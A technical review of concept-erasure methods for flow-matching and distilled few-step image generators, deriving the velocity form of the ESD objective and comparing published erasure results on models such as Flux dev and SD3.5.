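# Erasing concepts from guidance-distilled, few-step and flow-matching image generators

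## Flow-matching generators, guidance and distillation

Concept erasure edits a trained image generator so that it stops producing a chosen concept, such as nudity, a cartoon character or a living painter's style. Developers who publish a model's weights cannot rely on an external filter, because anyone who downloads the weights can switch the filter off. Erasure instead changes the weights or the way the model computes an image from them. *Haste Makes Waste?* (Ziv and Sharif, 2026) observes that researchers designed and tested most erasure methods on early versions of Stable Diffusion, an open text-to-image model that predicts noise and takes dozens of steps to make an image. Many newer generators predict a velocity instead of noise. Some also have guidance, the mechanism that makes an image follow its prompt closely, built into their weights, and the fast ones finish an image in one to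 eight steps. Each of these changes alters something that the older erasure methods relied on.

### From noise to velocity

An autoencoder compresses an image into a smaller array of numbers, called the latent. These generators learn to turn random noise into a plausible latent that fits a text prompt, and the autoencoder's decoder then converts that latent into pixels.

In a noise-predicting diffusion model, training starts by mixing a clean latent $x_0$ with Gaussian noise $\epsilon$:

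$$z = \sqrt{\bar\alpha}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha}\,\epsilon$$

The number $\bar\alpha$ falls from about 1 (a clean image) to about 0 (pure noise) along a fixed schedule. The network sees $z$, the prompt and the position on the schedule, and has to guess $\epsilon$. From its guess $\hat\epsilon$ one can work out which clean image the model currently expects. Gandikota and Bau (2025), in *Distilling Diversity and Control in Diffusion Models*, use this estimate to look at what a model is heading for partway through generation:

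$$\hat x_0 = \frac{z - \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha}\,\hat\epsilon}{\sqrt{\bar\alpha}}$$

Dividing by $\sqrt{\bar\alpha}$ makes the estimated image sensitive to errors in the predicted noise when the noise level is high. At $\bar\alpha = 0.01$, the division makes these errors about ten times larger.

Flow matching uses a simpler mixture. In the version called rectified flow, which Stable Diffusion 3.5 and the Flux models from the company Black Forest Labs both use, the noisy latent lies on a straight line between a clean latent $x_0$ and a noise sample $x_1$:

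$$z = (1-\sigma)\,x_0 + \sigma\,x_1$$

Here $\sigma$ is the noise level, 1 for pure noise and 0 for a clean image. As $\sigma$ grows, $z$ moves along the line at a constant rate, and that rate is the velocity:

$$v = \frac{dz}{d\sigma} = x_1 - x_0$$

Each training step draws an image $x_0$, a noise sample $x_1$ and a noise level $\sigma$, and combines them into $z$. The loss is the squared difference between the network's output $v_\theta(z,c,\sigma)$, where $c$ is the prompt, and the velocity $x_1 - x_0$. The velocity points from image to noise, so generation follows it backwards. The estimated clean image is now $\hat x_0 = z - \sigma v_\theta$, which requires no division.

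The two kinds of prediction carry the same information. Substituting the straight line into the definition of $v$ gives $v = (\hat x_1 - z)/(1-\sigma)$, where $\hat x_1$ is the model's implied guess at the noise. Choi and Yoon (2026), in *Safe Few-Step Generation via Velocity Editing*, give the equivalent relation to the score, the gradient of the log-probability of the noisy latent:

$$v(z) = -\frac{1}{1-\sigma}\,z - \frac{\sigma}{1-\sigma}\,\nabla_z \log p_\sigma(z)$$

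This is why it may be possible to translate a method written for noise prediction. A careless translation can go wrong in the factors that depend on $\sigma$.

To generate an image, a sampler starts from pure noise at $\sigma = 1$ and takes Euler steps, the plainest way of following a velocity field. It asks the model for the velocity at the current point, moves in a straight line to the next lower noise level $\sigma'$, and asks again:

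$$z_{\sigma'} = z_\sigma - (\sigma - \sigma')\,v_\theta(z_\sigma, c, \sigma)$$

The steps need not be the same size. The software port *Qwen Image Flash bf16* lists the noise levels of one four-step model as 1.0, 0.9, 0.75, 0.5 and 0, so the last step covers half the path.

An ordinary flow-matching model needs many steps even though it is trained on straight lines, because each line connects one image to one noise sample and the model's input doesn't identify the pair. Squared-error training makes the model predict the average of $x_1 - x_0$ over all the pairs that could have produced $z$. At $\sigma = 1$ the latent holds no trace of any image, so the best prediction is the noise minus the average of every image that fits the prompt. One full step from there lands on that average, which is a blur. With smaller steps, the model makes a new prediction after each one as the range of possible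 images narrows, so the path it follows bends. These paths are straighter than those of older diffusion models, but they still take many steps to follow. Ziv and Sharif run Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large (SD3.5 Large from here on) at its default of 28 steps and Flux dev, the best-known open Flux model, at 50.

### Classifier-free guidance

A model that simply follows its prompted prediction tends to produce images that fit the prompt loosely. The usual remedy is classifier-free guidance (CFG). At every step the sampler runs the model twice, once with the prompt $c$ and once with the null prompt $\varnothing$, an empty text, and extrapolates from the second prediction through the first:

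$$v_{\text{CFG}}(z,c,\sigma;\omega) = v_\theta(z,\varnothing,\sigma) + \omega\,\big(v_\theta(z,c,\sigma) - v_\theta(z,\varnothing,\sigma)\big)$$

The guidance scale $\omega$ sets how far to move from the null-prompt prediction toward the prompted one. At $\omega = 1$ the null-prompt terms cancel, leaving the prompted prediction. Above 1 the sampler overshoots it. For example, if a coordinate of the velocity is 0.2 without the prompt and 0.3 with it, a scale of 3.5 gives 0.55. Noise-predicting models use the same formula with $\epsilon$ in place of $v$.

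When $c$ names a concept to erase, the difference in the brackets is the concept direction, $\delta$. It is the model's estimate of what the concept adds to the picture at that point. Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD), a 2023 method that much later work builds on, trains a model to move against $\delta$.

Guidance requires a lot of extra computation. According to the model card for the *Qwen-Image Full Distillation Accelerated Model*, Qwen-Image, an open generator from Alibaba, makes 80 passes through the network for 40 steps with guidance. The accelerated version takes 15 steps without guidance, which requires only 15 passes, and runs about five times as fast.

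### Guidance distillation and step distillation

That saving has two separate sources, which people often confuse because both are called distillation. In distillation, a student network learns to imitate a teacher network, usually starting from a copy of the teacher's weights.

Guidance distillation removes the second pass. The student receives $\omega$ as an extra input and learns to output in one pass what the teacher produces by combining two. The number of steps need not change. The standard example is Flux dev, which Black Forest Labs distilled from the closed-weight Flux Pro and which still takes 50 steps by default. Its 50 passes are only slightly fewer than the 56 used by SD3.5 Large, which is not distilled and takes 28 steps of two passes each.

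Step distillation trains a student model to generate images in fewer steps, by making long jumps that would give a blurry result in an ordinary model. It is separate from guidance distillation, and developers may mention both even when they used neither. For example, the model card for *FLUX.2 klein base 4B*, a small model of the second Flux generation, describes it as trained "without step or guidance distillation".

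Step distillation often builds guidance into the student as well. A student trained to imitate the teacher's guided images reproduces the effect of guidance at the teacher's scale and has no input for changing it. Ziv and Sharif call this "bake-in". Applying guidance to such a student adds it a second time. Developers usually don't disclose the scale, and neither Stability AI, which makes Stable Diffusion, nor Black Forest Labs has done so for its early fast models. One exception is NVIDIA's four-step student of Qwen-Image, whose teacher ran at a scale of 4.0 during distillation, according to the model card *Qwen Image Flash*.

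A model can also be distilled to use fewer steps without distilling its guidance. In *Shortcutting Pre-trained Flow Matching Diffusion Models is Almost Free Lunch*, Cai, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2025) timed two four-step versions of SD3.5 Large. Their own student's network time was nearly twice that of Stability AI's Turbo model (1.81 against 0.94), as would be expected if it still ran one pass with the prompt and one without at every step. On Flux, where the teacher needs only one pass per step, their student took the same time as the competing models.

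### How a student learns to take long steps

Progressive distillation, the oldest method, trains a student to do in one step what its teacher does in two, then uses that student as the next teacher and repeats. Most of the methods behind today's fast models are less direct.

Adversarial diffusion distillation (ADD) trains the student with two signals. One pulls its output towards the teacher's. The other comes from a discriminator, a second network trained to distinguish the student's images from real ones, while the student is trained to produce images that the discriminator classifies as real. Because a discriminator can easily detect a blurred average, this signal pushes the student to produce one sharp image. ADD was used to train SDXL Turbo, the fast version of the noise-predicting Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL), and SD3.5 Turbo, both of which can produce an image in one to four steps. SDXL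 Lightning combines an adversarial signal with progressive distillation, which reduces the number of steps in stages.

Latent adversarial diffusion distillation (LADD) moves adversarial training into latent space, which avoids decoding every training image into pixels. The discriminator works on features from the frozen teacher and compares the student's outputs with images the teacher generated. Flux schnell, the fast model of the first Flux generation, was trained with LADD. Black Forest Labs has not said which model was the teacher, which makes it harder to measure what distillation changed.

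Every point on a sampling path leads to the same clean image, so a consistency method trains the student to predict the same image from a noisier and a less noisy point on one path. Once the student does this everywhere, it can turn noise into an image in one step. Latent consistency models, which apply the method in latent space, still usually take four to eight steps to improve quality.

Cai and colleagues' shortcut consistency flow matching (SCFM) applies a similar idea to velocities. If two equal Euler steps from $z$ use the velocities $v_1$ and $v_2$, a single step of double length reaches the same place with velocity $(v_1 + v_2)/2$, so that average becomes the student's target. The frozen teacher supplies the two small steps in one part of the training objective, and a slowly updated running average of the student's weights supplies them in another. The method is designed for three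 to eight steps and needs far less compute than adversarial distillation. The student also stays closer to the teacher because the teacher remains in the objective throughout. Ziv and Sharif used SCFM to turn Flux dev into a fast model, Flux SCFM, because they wanted a Flux student whose teacher they knew.

Distribution matching trains the student so that its images, taken together, are distributed like the teacher's, without requiring it to reproduce any particular path. DMD2, the common version, continually trains an auxiliary diffusion model on the student's current images. The difference between how the teacher and this auxiliary model denoise a student image gives the direction in which to shift the student.

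MeanFlow changes what the network predicts. An ordinary flow-matching model gives the velocity at one noise level; a MeanFlow model gives the average velocity over an interval from $\sigma$ down to a lower level $r$:

$$u(z_\sigma, r, \sigma) = \frac{1}{\sigma - r}\int_r^{\sigma} v(z_\tau, \tau)\,d\tau$$

If the model predicts the average velocity $u$ correctly, the step $z_r = z_\sigma - (\sigma - r)\,u$ is exact at any length, because $u$ already accounts for the bends in the path. MeanFlow can generate images in one step on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. For text-to-image generation, Choi and Yoon use a four-step MeanFlow model distilled from Flux.

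### LoRA adapters

Both distillation and erasure often work through low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a cheap way of changing a large network. Instead of updating a weight matrix $\theta$ directly, the developer freezes it and trains a correction:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + BA, \qquad B \in \mathbb{R}^{d_{\text{out}} \times r},\quad A \in \mathbb{R}^{r \times d_{\text{in}}}$$

The rank $r$ is small. A rank-64 correction to a 3,000 by 3,000 matrix has only 384,000 parameters, compared with nine million in the full matrix. Flux SCFM is a rank-64 adapter on top of Flux dev.

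Since the correction is a separate object, a user can train it on one model and add it to another with the same architecture. Gandikota and Bau did this with SDXL and four of its distilled students, using adapters that control a single attribute, such as a person's age, or add a style. They measured the percentage change in similarity between the image and a description of the attribute. The adapters carried over, but their strength varied between models. An adapter for smiling, trained on the base model, changed the similarity by 19.7% on that model, 33.5% on SDXL Turbo and 14.0% on SDXL Lightning. Krea, a company that publishes a flow-matching generator in a slow and a fast version, tells its users to train adapters on the slow model and apply them on the fast one. Whether an adapter that removes something transfers as well as one that adds something is a separate question.

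### The models in use

Several fast open models came out in 2026. In June, Krea released a base checkpoint, Krea 2 Raw, and a distilled one, Krea 2 Turbo, along with the *Krea 2 Technical Report* (Lee, 2026). Hugging Face's *Krea 2* documentation recommends 28 steps with guidance for Raw and eight steps without guidance for Turbo. In October, Alibaba's Qwen team released Qwen-Image-2.1-Turbo, which takes eight steps where its base model takes 40 (gen-ai.news, *Alibaba Qwen Releases Qwen-Image-2.1-Turbo, an 8-Step 7B Image Model*, 2026). The newest Flux with open weights, also released in October, comes as a base model for fine-tuning and a step-distilled model for speed. The timings in Black Forest Labs' *FLUX 3 Image Klein* (2026) use 50 steps for the base model and 16 for the distilled one, so not every step-distilled model falls in the one-to-eight-step range.

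A slightly older group of models remains in wide use. Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.2 klein 4B* runs in four steps. The model cards for *Z Image Turbo*, a distribution-matching student, and *ERNIE Image Turbo* both recommend eight steps. The guidance setting is 0 for Z Image Turbo and 1 for the other two because their software follows different conventions. Both settings mean that the sampler makes one pass per step and adds no guidance of its own.

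| Model | Predicts | Guidance | Usual steps | Known teacher | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SDXL | noise | CFG, two passes | 20–100 | none | Gandikota and Bau |
| SDXL Turbo | noise | baked in | 1–4 | SDXL | Gandikota and Bau |
| SD3.5 Large | velocity | CFG, two passes | 28 | none | Ziv and Sharif |
| SD3.5 Turbo | velocity | baked in, scale undisclosed | 1–4 | SD3.5 Large | Ziv and Sharif |
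| Flux dev | velocity | distilled, scale is an input | 50 | Flux Pro (closed) | Ziv and Sharif |
| Flux schnell | velocity | baked in, scale undisclosed | 1–4 | undisclosed | Ziv and Sharif |
| Flux SCFM | velocity | distilled, scale is an input | 4 | Flux dev | Ziv and Sharif |
| Flux.2 klein 4B | velocity | none added when sampling | 4 | a larger Flux.2 model | Black Forest Labs |
| Qwen-Image-Flash (NVIDIA) | velocity | baked in at 4.0 | 4 | Qwen-Image | *Qwen Image Flash* |
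| Z-Image-Turbo | velocity | none added when sampling | 8 | Z-Image | *Z Image Turbo* |
| Krea 2 Turbo | velocity | none added when sampling | 8 | Krea 2 | Hugging Face |

Erasure research lags behind these releases. Ziv and Sharif published in October 2026 but tested SD3.5 and the first Flux generation, both from 2024.

### What erasure aims at, and how researchers score it

An erasure method must make a concept unavailable and leave everything else unchanged. Either goal is trivial alone. For example, a model that returns a grey square for every prompt never produces nudity. The usual attacker can enter any prompt but cannot access the model itself, though with open weights it is also reasonable to consider one who can. Some methods, such as ESD, retrain the weights. Others rewrite a few layers using a formula, or leave the weights unchanged and intervene during image generation.

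Most experiments erase nudity, largely because automatic detectors for it exist. The basic measure is the unsafe rate, the share of generated images that a detector flags. NudeNet is a convolutional network that draws boxes around body parts and gives each box a confidence score. Ziv and Sharif count an image as unsafe if NudeNet finds exposed buttocks, female breasts, an anus or genitals of either sex with a confidence of at least 0.2. SD-Checker, the filter that shipped with early Stable Diffusion, turns the whole image into a vector with CLIP, a model that places images and texts in a common space. It flags the image if the vector is too close to any of a fixed set of unsafe concepts.

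SD-Checker is much stricter than NudeNet. On images that SD3.5 Large made from 1,000 sexually explicit prompts, NudeNet flagged 24% and SD-Checker 54%. A rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which detector was used, and rates from different detectors are not comparable.

A user who gets a harmless picture can try again. NudeNet@5 and SD-Checker@5 account for this by counting a prompt as unsafe if the detector flags any of five images generated from different random noise. For SD3.5 Large, the NudeNet figure rises from 24% with one image to 52% with five. If every prompt had the same 24% risk on each try, the figure for five would be about 75%. The lower result implies that the risk varies between prompts, with some nearly always producing nudity and others rarely doing so.

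Attack success rate is the share of adversarial prompts that still make the model generate the concept. Ring-A-Bell builds these prompts using only the text encoder, while UnlearnDiffAtk uses the image model's weights to optimise a suffix for each prompt. MMA-Diffusion is another common set. The detector is often NudeNet again, but attack success rates are not interchangeable with ordinary unsafe rates. For example, Flux schnell without erasure scores 23% on the 1,000 explicit prompts and 85% on Ring-A-Bell.

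To measure how well erasure preserves everything else, Ziv and Sharif rely mainly on HPSv2, a model trained on human choices between images that scores how much people would like an image as a response to its prompt. HPSv2 scores fall in a narrow range. For scale, SD3.5 Turbo scores 0.287 with four steps and 0.255 with one, a drop of about 0.03. Most erasure methods lower the score by a few thousandths.

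Two older measures remain common. The Fréchet inception distance (FID) compares the statistics of a large set of generated images with those of real photographs. Poor quality and lack of variety both raise it, so lower is better. The CLIP score is the similarity between an image and its prompt in CLIP's common space, often multiplied by 100. A high score is good on harmless prompts, but some erasure papers also compute the similarity to the erased concept, where a low score is good. FID and the CLIP score can disagree. In Gandikota and Bau's figures, going from SDXL at 50 steps to a four-step distribution-matching student cut the time per image from 9.2 seconds to 0.64 and barely changed the CLIP score (31.8 to 31.7), but FID worsened from 12.7 to 15.5. The student's images still matched their prompts, but separate comparisons of images made from the same prompt showed that they resembled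 one another more than SDXL's did.

None of these measures involves a person looking at the images. Ziv and Sharif concede that human judgement would be the better standard, but it is impractical because someone would have to view the explicit images. Earlier work found that both nudity detectors agree reasonably well with human annotators, which gives some reassurance about results on undefended models. But an erased model may produce distorted or half-covered bodies, and a detector's failure to flag them is weaker evidence that the concept is gone.

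## The negative-guidance objective, from noise to velocity

Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023) introduced ESD in *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*. ESD needs only the concept's name, not pictures of it, because it computes the concept direction $\delta$ from the model's own predictions.

The reasoning starts from probabilities. Let $p^*(x)$ be the probability that the original model produces image $x$, and $p^*(c \mid x)$ the probability that $x$ shows concept $c$. ESD aims for a new model in which an image becomes rarer the more clearly it shows $c$:

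$$p_\theta(x) \propto \frac{p^*(x)}{p^*(c \mid x)^{\eta}}$$

The exponent $\eta$ sets the strength. Taking the gradient of the logarithm turns the division into a subtraction, and Bayes' rule then splits the concept term into two quantities that the model can estimate:

$$\nabla \log p_\theta(x) = \nabla \log p^*(x) - \eta\,\big[\nabla \log p^*(x \mid c) - \nabla \log p^*(x)\big]$$

A noise prediction is the score multiplied by a negative factor, and at a given noise level the factor is the same for every term. So noise predictions can take the place of the gradients (ESD does this at every noise level, which is an approximation):

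$$\epsilon_{\text{target}} = \epsilon^*(z,\varnothing) - \eta\,\big[\epsilon^*(z,c) - \epsilon^*(z,\varnothing)\big]$$

The term in brackets is $\delta$. ESD subtracts a multiple of $\delta$ where classifier-free guidance would add it. At $\eta = 0$ the target is the null-prompt prediction, and a model trained on it would treat the word "nudity" like an empty prompt. At $\eta = 1$, the usual setting, the target is as far from the null-prompt prediction as the original concept prediction is, but in the opposite direction.

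### One training step

ESD starts with two copies of the model. One stays frozen, with weights $\theta^*$, and the other, with weights $\theta$, receives the edits. Each update then goes as follows:

1. Draw random noise and a random stopping point. Run the edited model from the noise with the concept prompt until it reaches the stopping point. The result, $z$, is a half-finished picture of the concept.
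2. Run the frozen model on $z$ twice, once with the concept prompt and once with the null prompt, and combine the two predictions into the target.
3. Run the edited model on $z$ with the concept prompt and measure the squared difference from the target:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ESD}} = \big\|\epsilon_\theta(z,c) - \epsilon_{\text{target}}\big\|_2^2$$

4. Adjust $\theta$ to reduce this loss.

Ziv and Sharif call latents made this way on-policy, because they come from the model's own sampling run. Adding noise to a finished image instead gives off-policy latents.

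Most of the computation goes into the first step, generating the latent. *Continual Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models by Suppressing Cross-Edit Interference* (2026) gives a typical configuration of 200 updates at $\eta = 1$, with latents from a 50-step sampler at guidance scale 3. If the stopping point is chosen uniformly, each latent takes about 25 steps on average, with two passes per step, while the loss takes three passes in total. *GEM* (Grebe, Braun and colleagues, 2026), which proposes a faster method, reports that erasing nudity from Flux dev with ESD took 32 minutes.

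ESD has two variants. ESD-x changes only the cross-attention layers, through which the prompt enters the image network in early versions of Stable Diffusion. Its effect is narrow and depends on the prompt naming the concept, so it suits erasing an artist's style. ESD-u changes all the other layers. Gandikota and colleagues recommend it for erasing nudity, because a prompt can produce a nude image without mentioning nudity. *Set You Straight* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) compared the two on Stable Diffusion 1.4 with 4,703 prompts from I2P, a standard set of prompts that tend to produce inappropriate images. NudeNet detected 743 body parts in the original model's images, 315 after ESD-x and 123 after ESD-u. These counts include armpits, bellies and feet, so they overstate the amount of explicit content.

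The erasure also damages neighbouring concepts. *Closed-Form Concept Erasure via Double Projections* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) measured this by erasing ten kinds of object from Stable Diffusion 1.4, one at a time. A classifier's average accuracy on the erased object fell from 85.9% to 7.2%, and its accuracy on the other nine fell by 19.5 percentage points.

Ordinary guidance at sampling time strengthens the erasure. If training succeeds and leaves the null-prompt prediction unchanged, the edited model's concept direction is $-\eta\delta$, and a sampler with guidance scale $\omega$ shifts the prediction by $-\omega\eta\delta$. A sampler that adds no guidance of its own doesn't apply the multiplier $\omega$.

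### The same target in velocities

Papers that apply ESD to flow-matching models usually just replace each $\epsilon$ in the loss with a $v$. Ziv and Sharif do this, as do Grebe and colleagues. The algebra below justifies the replacement, but it is not a published finding.

Rearranged for the noise, here written $\epsilon$ instead of $x_1$, the rectified-flow relation between noise and velocity is

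$$\epsilon = z + (1-\sigma)\,v$$

The same relation converts any velocity prediction into a noise prediction. Collecting terms, the ESD target is $(1+\eta)\,\epsilon^*(\varnothing) - \eta\,\epsilon^*(c)$. Substituting for both predictions gives

$$\epsilon_{\text{target}} = \big[(1+\eta) - \eta\big]\,z + (1-\sigma)\big[(1+\eta)\,v^*(\varnothing) - \eta\,v^*(c)\big] = z + (1-\sigma)\,v_{\text{target}}$$

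where

$$v_{\text{target}} = v^*(\varnothing) - \eta\,\big[v^*(c) - v^*(\varnothing)\big]$$

The coefficients $1+\eta$ and $-\eta$ sum to one, so the $z$ terms add up to a single $z$, as the conversion requires. The noise target and the velocity target therefore describe the same prediction in different units. If the coefficients had any other sum, a leftover multiple of the latent would remain.

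Other methods have also been converted from noise to velocity. *Stratified Multi-View Aggregation for Score Distillation* (2026) adapts a 3D-generation technique from a noise-predicting model to Flux dev, using the same path and velocity. Its loss carries over unchanged because it compares clean images. Choi and Yoon start from a correction to the score, and converting it to a velocity introduces a factor of $\sigma/(1-\sigma)$, which is 1 at $\sigma = 0.5$ and 9 at $\sigma = 0.9$. ESD needs no such factor in its target because it builds the target entirely from the model's own predictions.

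### Where the two losses differ

A factor does appear in the loss. The $z$ terms cancel when one noise prediction is subtracted from another, which leaves

$$\big\|\epsilon_\theta - \epsilon_{\text{target}}\big\|_2^2 = (1-\sigma)^2\,\big\|v_\theta - v_{\text{target}}\big\|_2^2$$

For example, suppose a latent has two coordinates and the frozen model predicts $v^*(\varnothing) = (1, 0)$ and $v^*(c) = (1, 2)$. The concept direction is $(0, 2)$, so with $\eta = 1$ the velocity target is $(1, -2)$. The first coordinate is unchanged because the concept does not affect it. Before training, the edited model still predicts $(1, 2)$, which misses the target by 4 in the second coordinate and gives a loss of 16.

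On the noise route, with $\sigma = 0.75$ and $z = (0, 0)$, the noise predictions are a quarter of the velocities, $(0.25, 0)$ and $(0.25, 0.5)$, and the target is $(0.25, -0.5)$. Dividing this target by 0.25 gives the velocity target $(1, -2)$ again. But the edited model's noise prediction is 1 away from its target, so the loss is 1, a sixteenth of the velocity loss.

The balance of the loss between noise levels matters more than its overall size, which has little effect because the usual optimisers rescale their steps. The table shows how each loss would divide its weight among the four noise levels at which one four-step Qwen model makes predictions, if velocity errors were equally large at all four.

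| Noise level $\sigma$ | Factor $(1-\sigma)^2$ | Share of noise loss | Share of velocity loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 0% | 25% |
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 3% | 25% |
| 0.75 | 0.0625 | 19% | 25% |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 78% | 25% |

At $\sigma = 1$ the noise loss is zero whatever velocity the model predicts, because the latent is itself the noise and the implied noise prediction is always correct. Converting a flow model's outputs to noise predictions and applying the original loss would therefore give no training signal to the first of the four steps and very little to the second, whereas the velocity loss trains all four.

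Both losses reach zero at the same predictions, so the weighting would make no difference to a network that could match the target everywhere. But erasure runs stop after hundreds or thousands of updates, and often train only a small adapter shared across all noise levels. The model then can't match the target everywhere, and the weighting affects which noise levels it fits best. How often training samples each noise level has a similar effect, so two ports of ESD with identical formulas can still behave differently.

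### Whether ESD is incompatible with flow matching

ESD can be applied to flow-matching models, although its original code would need changes. Converting the objective from noise to velocity takes one line and preserves the target exactly. Two papers nevertheless state that ESD cannot run on these models. Zhang and colleagues leave it out of their Flux experiments on the grounds that ESD works on predicted noise, whereas flow-matching models predict vector fields.

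The ESD loss needs only a latent, its noise level and the model's predictions at that level, so it does not require a fixed noise schedule. The schedule determines which noise levels the sampler visits, and a training loop can read those from the scheduler at each step. Kumar, Dziedzic and colleagues (2025), in *Beautiful Images, Toxic Words*, instead see the schedule as an obstacle. They write that ESD depends on a fixed schedule, while the scheduler of Stable Diffusion 3, the flow-matching model before 3.5, adapts to its input.

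Because of this belief, they tested ESD only on Stable Diffusion 1.4 in their study of offensive words that appear as lettering inside images. That model can hardly produce legible lettering, and they concede that ESD's apparently good results may be an artefact of this.

Several groups have run ESD on flow-matching models. Grebe and colleagues report the widest set of results on Flux dev. They used NudeNet to detect nudity, the Q16 classifier to detect gore, and Google's Gemini to recognise people and characters.

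| Concept erased | Prompts | Flux dev | After ESD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Albert Einstein | naming him | 100% | 1% |
| Stitch (cartoon character) | naming him | 100% | 0% |
| Bloody gore | simple, e.g. "a photo of bloody gore" | 100% | 4% |
| Bloody gore | varied risky prompts | 83.9% | 73.7% |
| Nudity | simple, e.g. "a photo of a naked person" | 77% | 56% |
| Nudity | I2P | 20.2% | 17.6% |
| Nudity | Ring-A-Bell (adversarial) | 63.9% | 62.1% |

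They also erased Stitch from Stable Diffusion 3.5, which is closely related to the model Kumar and colleagues had ruled out. Gemini's recognition rate for Stitch fell from 100% to 6%.

ESD runs on these models and can remove a person or a character almost completely, but it has side effects. After ESD erased Einstein, Gemini recognised three other public figures in only 55% of their images. ESD does little against nudity. Gao, Lu and colleagues (2024) had found the same in *EraseAnything*, an erasure method for Flux, where their port of ESD reduced NudeNet's detections on the I2P prompts only from 605 to 506.

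The switch to velocities probably does not explain this weakness. Grebe and colleagues also tested Unified Concept Editing (UCE), which uses a formula to rewrite the layers that process the prompt and does not rely on noise or velocity predictions. On Flux, UCE left 18.7% of the I2P images unsafe, slightly more than ESD did.

Gao and colleagues point to the architecture. Flux processes text and image tokens together in a single attention operation, so it has no separate cross-attention layers and ESD-x has no obvious counterpart there. Flux dev also has its guidance built in, which may alter the concept direction. Results also depend on how well each method was adapted to Flux. UCE left 173 detections in Gao and colleagues' test, far fewer than ESD, but it also badly damaged ordinary images.

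Despite their criticism, Gao and colleagues keep an ESD term with $\eta = 1$ in their own method. Their printed equation for the term subtracts a squared length from a velocity, which is presumably a slip. *FlowErase-OPD* (2026) describes the term as the ESD loss applied to velocity predictions. *Differential Vector Erasure* (2026), which also compares its method with ESD on Flux dev, took some of its ported baselines from Gao and colleagues' EraseAnything repository, so the published results for ESD on Flux may not all be independent.

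### Reversing guidance only in the later steps

ESD applies its target at every noise level. Li and colleagues argue against this because the early steps of sampling establish a plausible layout and the later ones fill in details. Steering away from the concept at the start can therefore move the sample outside the distribution of natural images. Their method, ANT, reverses the guidance only from the middle of sampling onwards.

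They first tried the idea without any training. They ran Stable Diffusion 1.4 for 50 steps, counting down from 50, with ordinary guidance at the start and the sign of $\delta$ flipped from a chosen step:

$$\epsilon = \begin{cases}\epsilon(z,\varnothing) + s\,\delta & \text{before the switch}\\ \epsilon(z,\varnothing) - s\,\delta & \text{after it}\end{cases}$$

Switching at step 35 removed the requested attribute and kept the image natural. For example, a prompt for a doctor produced a person who was not a doctor. Switching at step 45 destroyed the structure of the image, and switching at step 25 changed only fine details.

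ANT turns this into a training objective with four terms. Above the switching point, the edited model learns to match $\epsilon^*(\varnothing) + \eta\delta$, which equals the original concept prediction when $\eta = 1$. Below that point, it learns to match the ESD target. The other two terms, one on each side of the switching point, keep the null-prompt prediction where it was.

Leaving the early steps out of the ESD loss isn't enough to protect them. Li and colleagues erased 100 celebrities at once and measured how often a face classifier still recognised 100 others. It recognised them 93.9% of the time with the original model and 77.9% with the ESD target applied at every step. Restricting the target to the later steps raised this only to 80.9%, and using all four terms together raised it to 88.1%. They suspect the shared weights are responsible, since an update aimed at low noise also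 changes predictions at high noise. The full method erased slightly less well, with the classifier recognising 4.3% of the erased faces, against 1.9% for the ESD target at every step.

The celebrity experiment is better evidence for ANT's timing idea than the nudity experiment, and it shows a moderate benefit. The nudity result looks more impressive, with 23 detections on I2P against 123 for ESD-u, but most of the improvement comes from a separate component, which selects the weights to train by intersecting many gradient maps. When Li and colleagues trained the whole network instead, the count rose to 295, which is worse than ESD-u.

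All this evidence comes from one noise-predicting model at 50 steps. Matching Stable Diffusion 1.4's schedule to the straight path by signal-to-noise ratio puts its three switching points at noise levels of roughly 0.89 (too early), 0.77 (about right) and 0.62 (too late). A four-step sampler has only three places where the sign could flip. On the four-step Qwen schedule, the prediction at 0.75 would be the first to use the reversed direction, so two steps would build the layout and two would steer away from the concept. With two equal steps, the first would jump from 1 to 0.5, past the whole useful range, and a one-step model has no later step to reverse.

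Even with a workable switching point, ANT may not work on a fast model. It relies on the first predictions being vague, so that the layout can form before the concept appears. A step-distilled student is trained to predict a sharp image from the first step, so the concept may already be in place when the reversal begins.

The velocity form of the ESD loss also conflicts with ANT, because it gives much more weight than the noise form does to high noise levels, which Li and colleagues want to protect. A developer who accepts their argument could multiply the velocity loss by $(1-\sigma)^2$ to restore the noise form's weighting, but this would leave the first step of a fast model untrained. Grebe and colleagues give some reason to doubt that training on early steps should be avoided. Their method trains only on the first ten steps when it erases nudity from Flux dev, and it reduces the unsafe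 rate on I2P to 6.8%. Unlike ESD and ANT, it also trains the model towards its prediction for a harmless prompt, which gives the early steps a natural image to move towards.

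## Training objectives written for velocity fields

On Flux dev, plain ESD does little against nudity and damages images of people and characters that were not meant to be erased. Several newer training objectives, written for flow-matching models, try to fix one or both problems. EraseAnything keeps the ESD target and adds terms that protect other concepts. EraseFlow and GEM train the model to respond to the concept prompt as it would to a harmless *anchor prompt*, such as "fully dressed" for nudity. FlowErase-RL scores finished images and rewards the model for good ones, without using a target prediction.

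### EraseAnything

Gao and colleagues train a LoRA adapter on Flux dev by alternating updates that erase the concept with updates that repair the damage to everything else.

The erasing update starts from the velocity form of the ESD loss and trains only the adapter. The original paper's equation contains an error that *FlowErase-RL* (2026) repeats, so implementing the loss from either paper gives something other than ESD. *EraseAnything++* (2026), an extension of the method by Gao and colleagues with Zhaoxin Fan as first author, prints the equation correctly.

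Gao and colleagues add an attention penalty to this loss. They found that Flux's joint attention has identifiable columns for each word of the prompt, which control how much the image draws on that word. Setting the columns for "Nike" to zero removes the brand from the picture, but it returns if a user types "Nikke". They therefore train the adapter to shrink those attention weights instead of deleting them. They also shuffle the words of each training prompt, because otherwise the adapter learns to suppress a position in the sentence rather than a meaning.

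The repairing update also has two terms. In EraseAnything++, one of them keeps the edited model's predictions for other concepts, $c_p$, where they were:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{keep}} = \big\| v_\theta(z,c_p) - v^*(z,c_p)\big\|_2^2$$

The original version instead used an ordinary flow-matching loss on six to ten generated images. The prompt for those images still contained the concept being erased (the paper's example uses "a nude girl" to preserve "girl"), so training on them seems likely to reteach the model some of the nudity.

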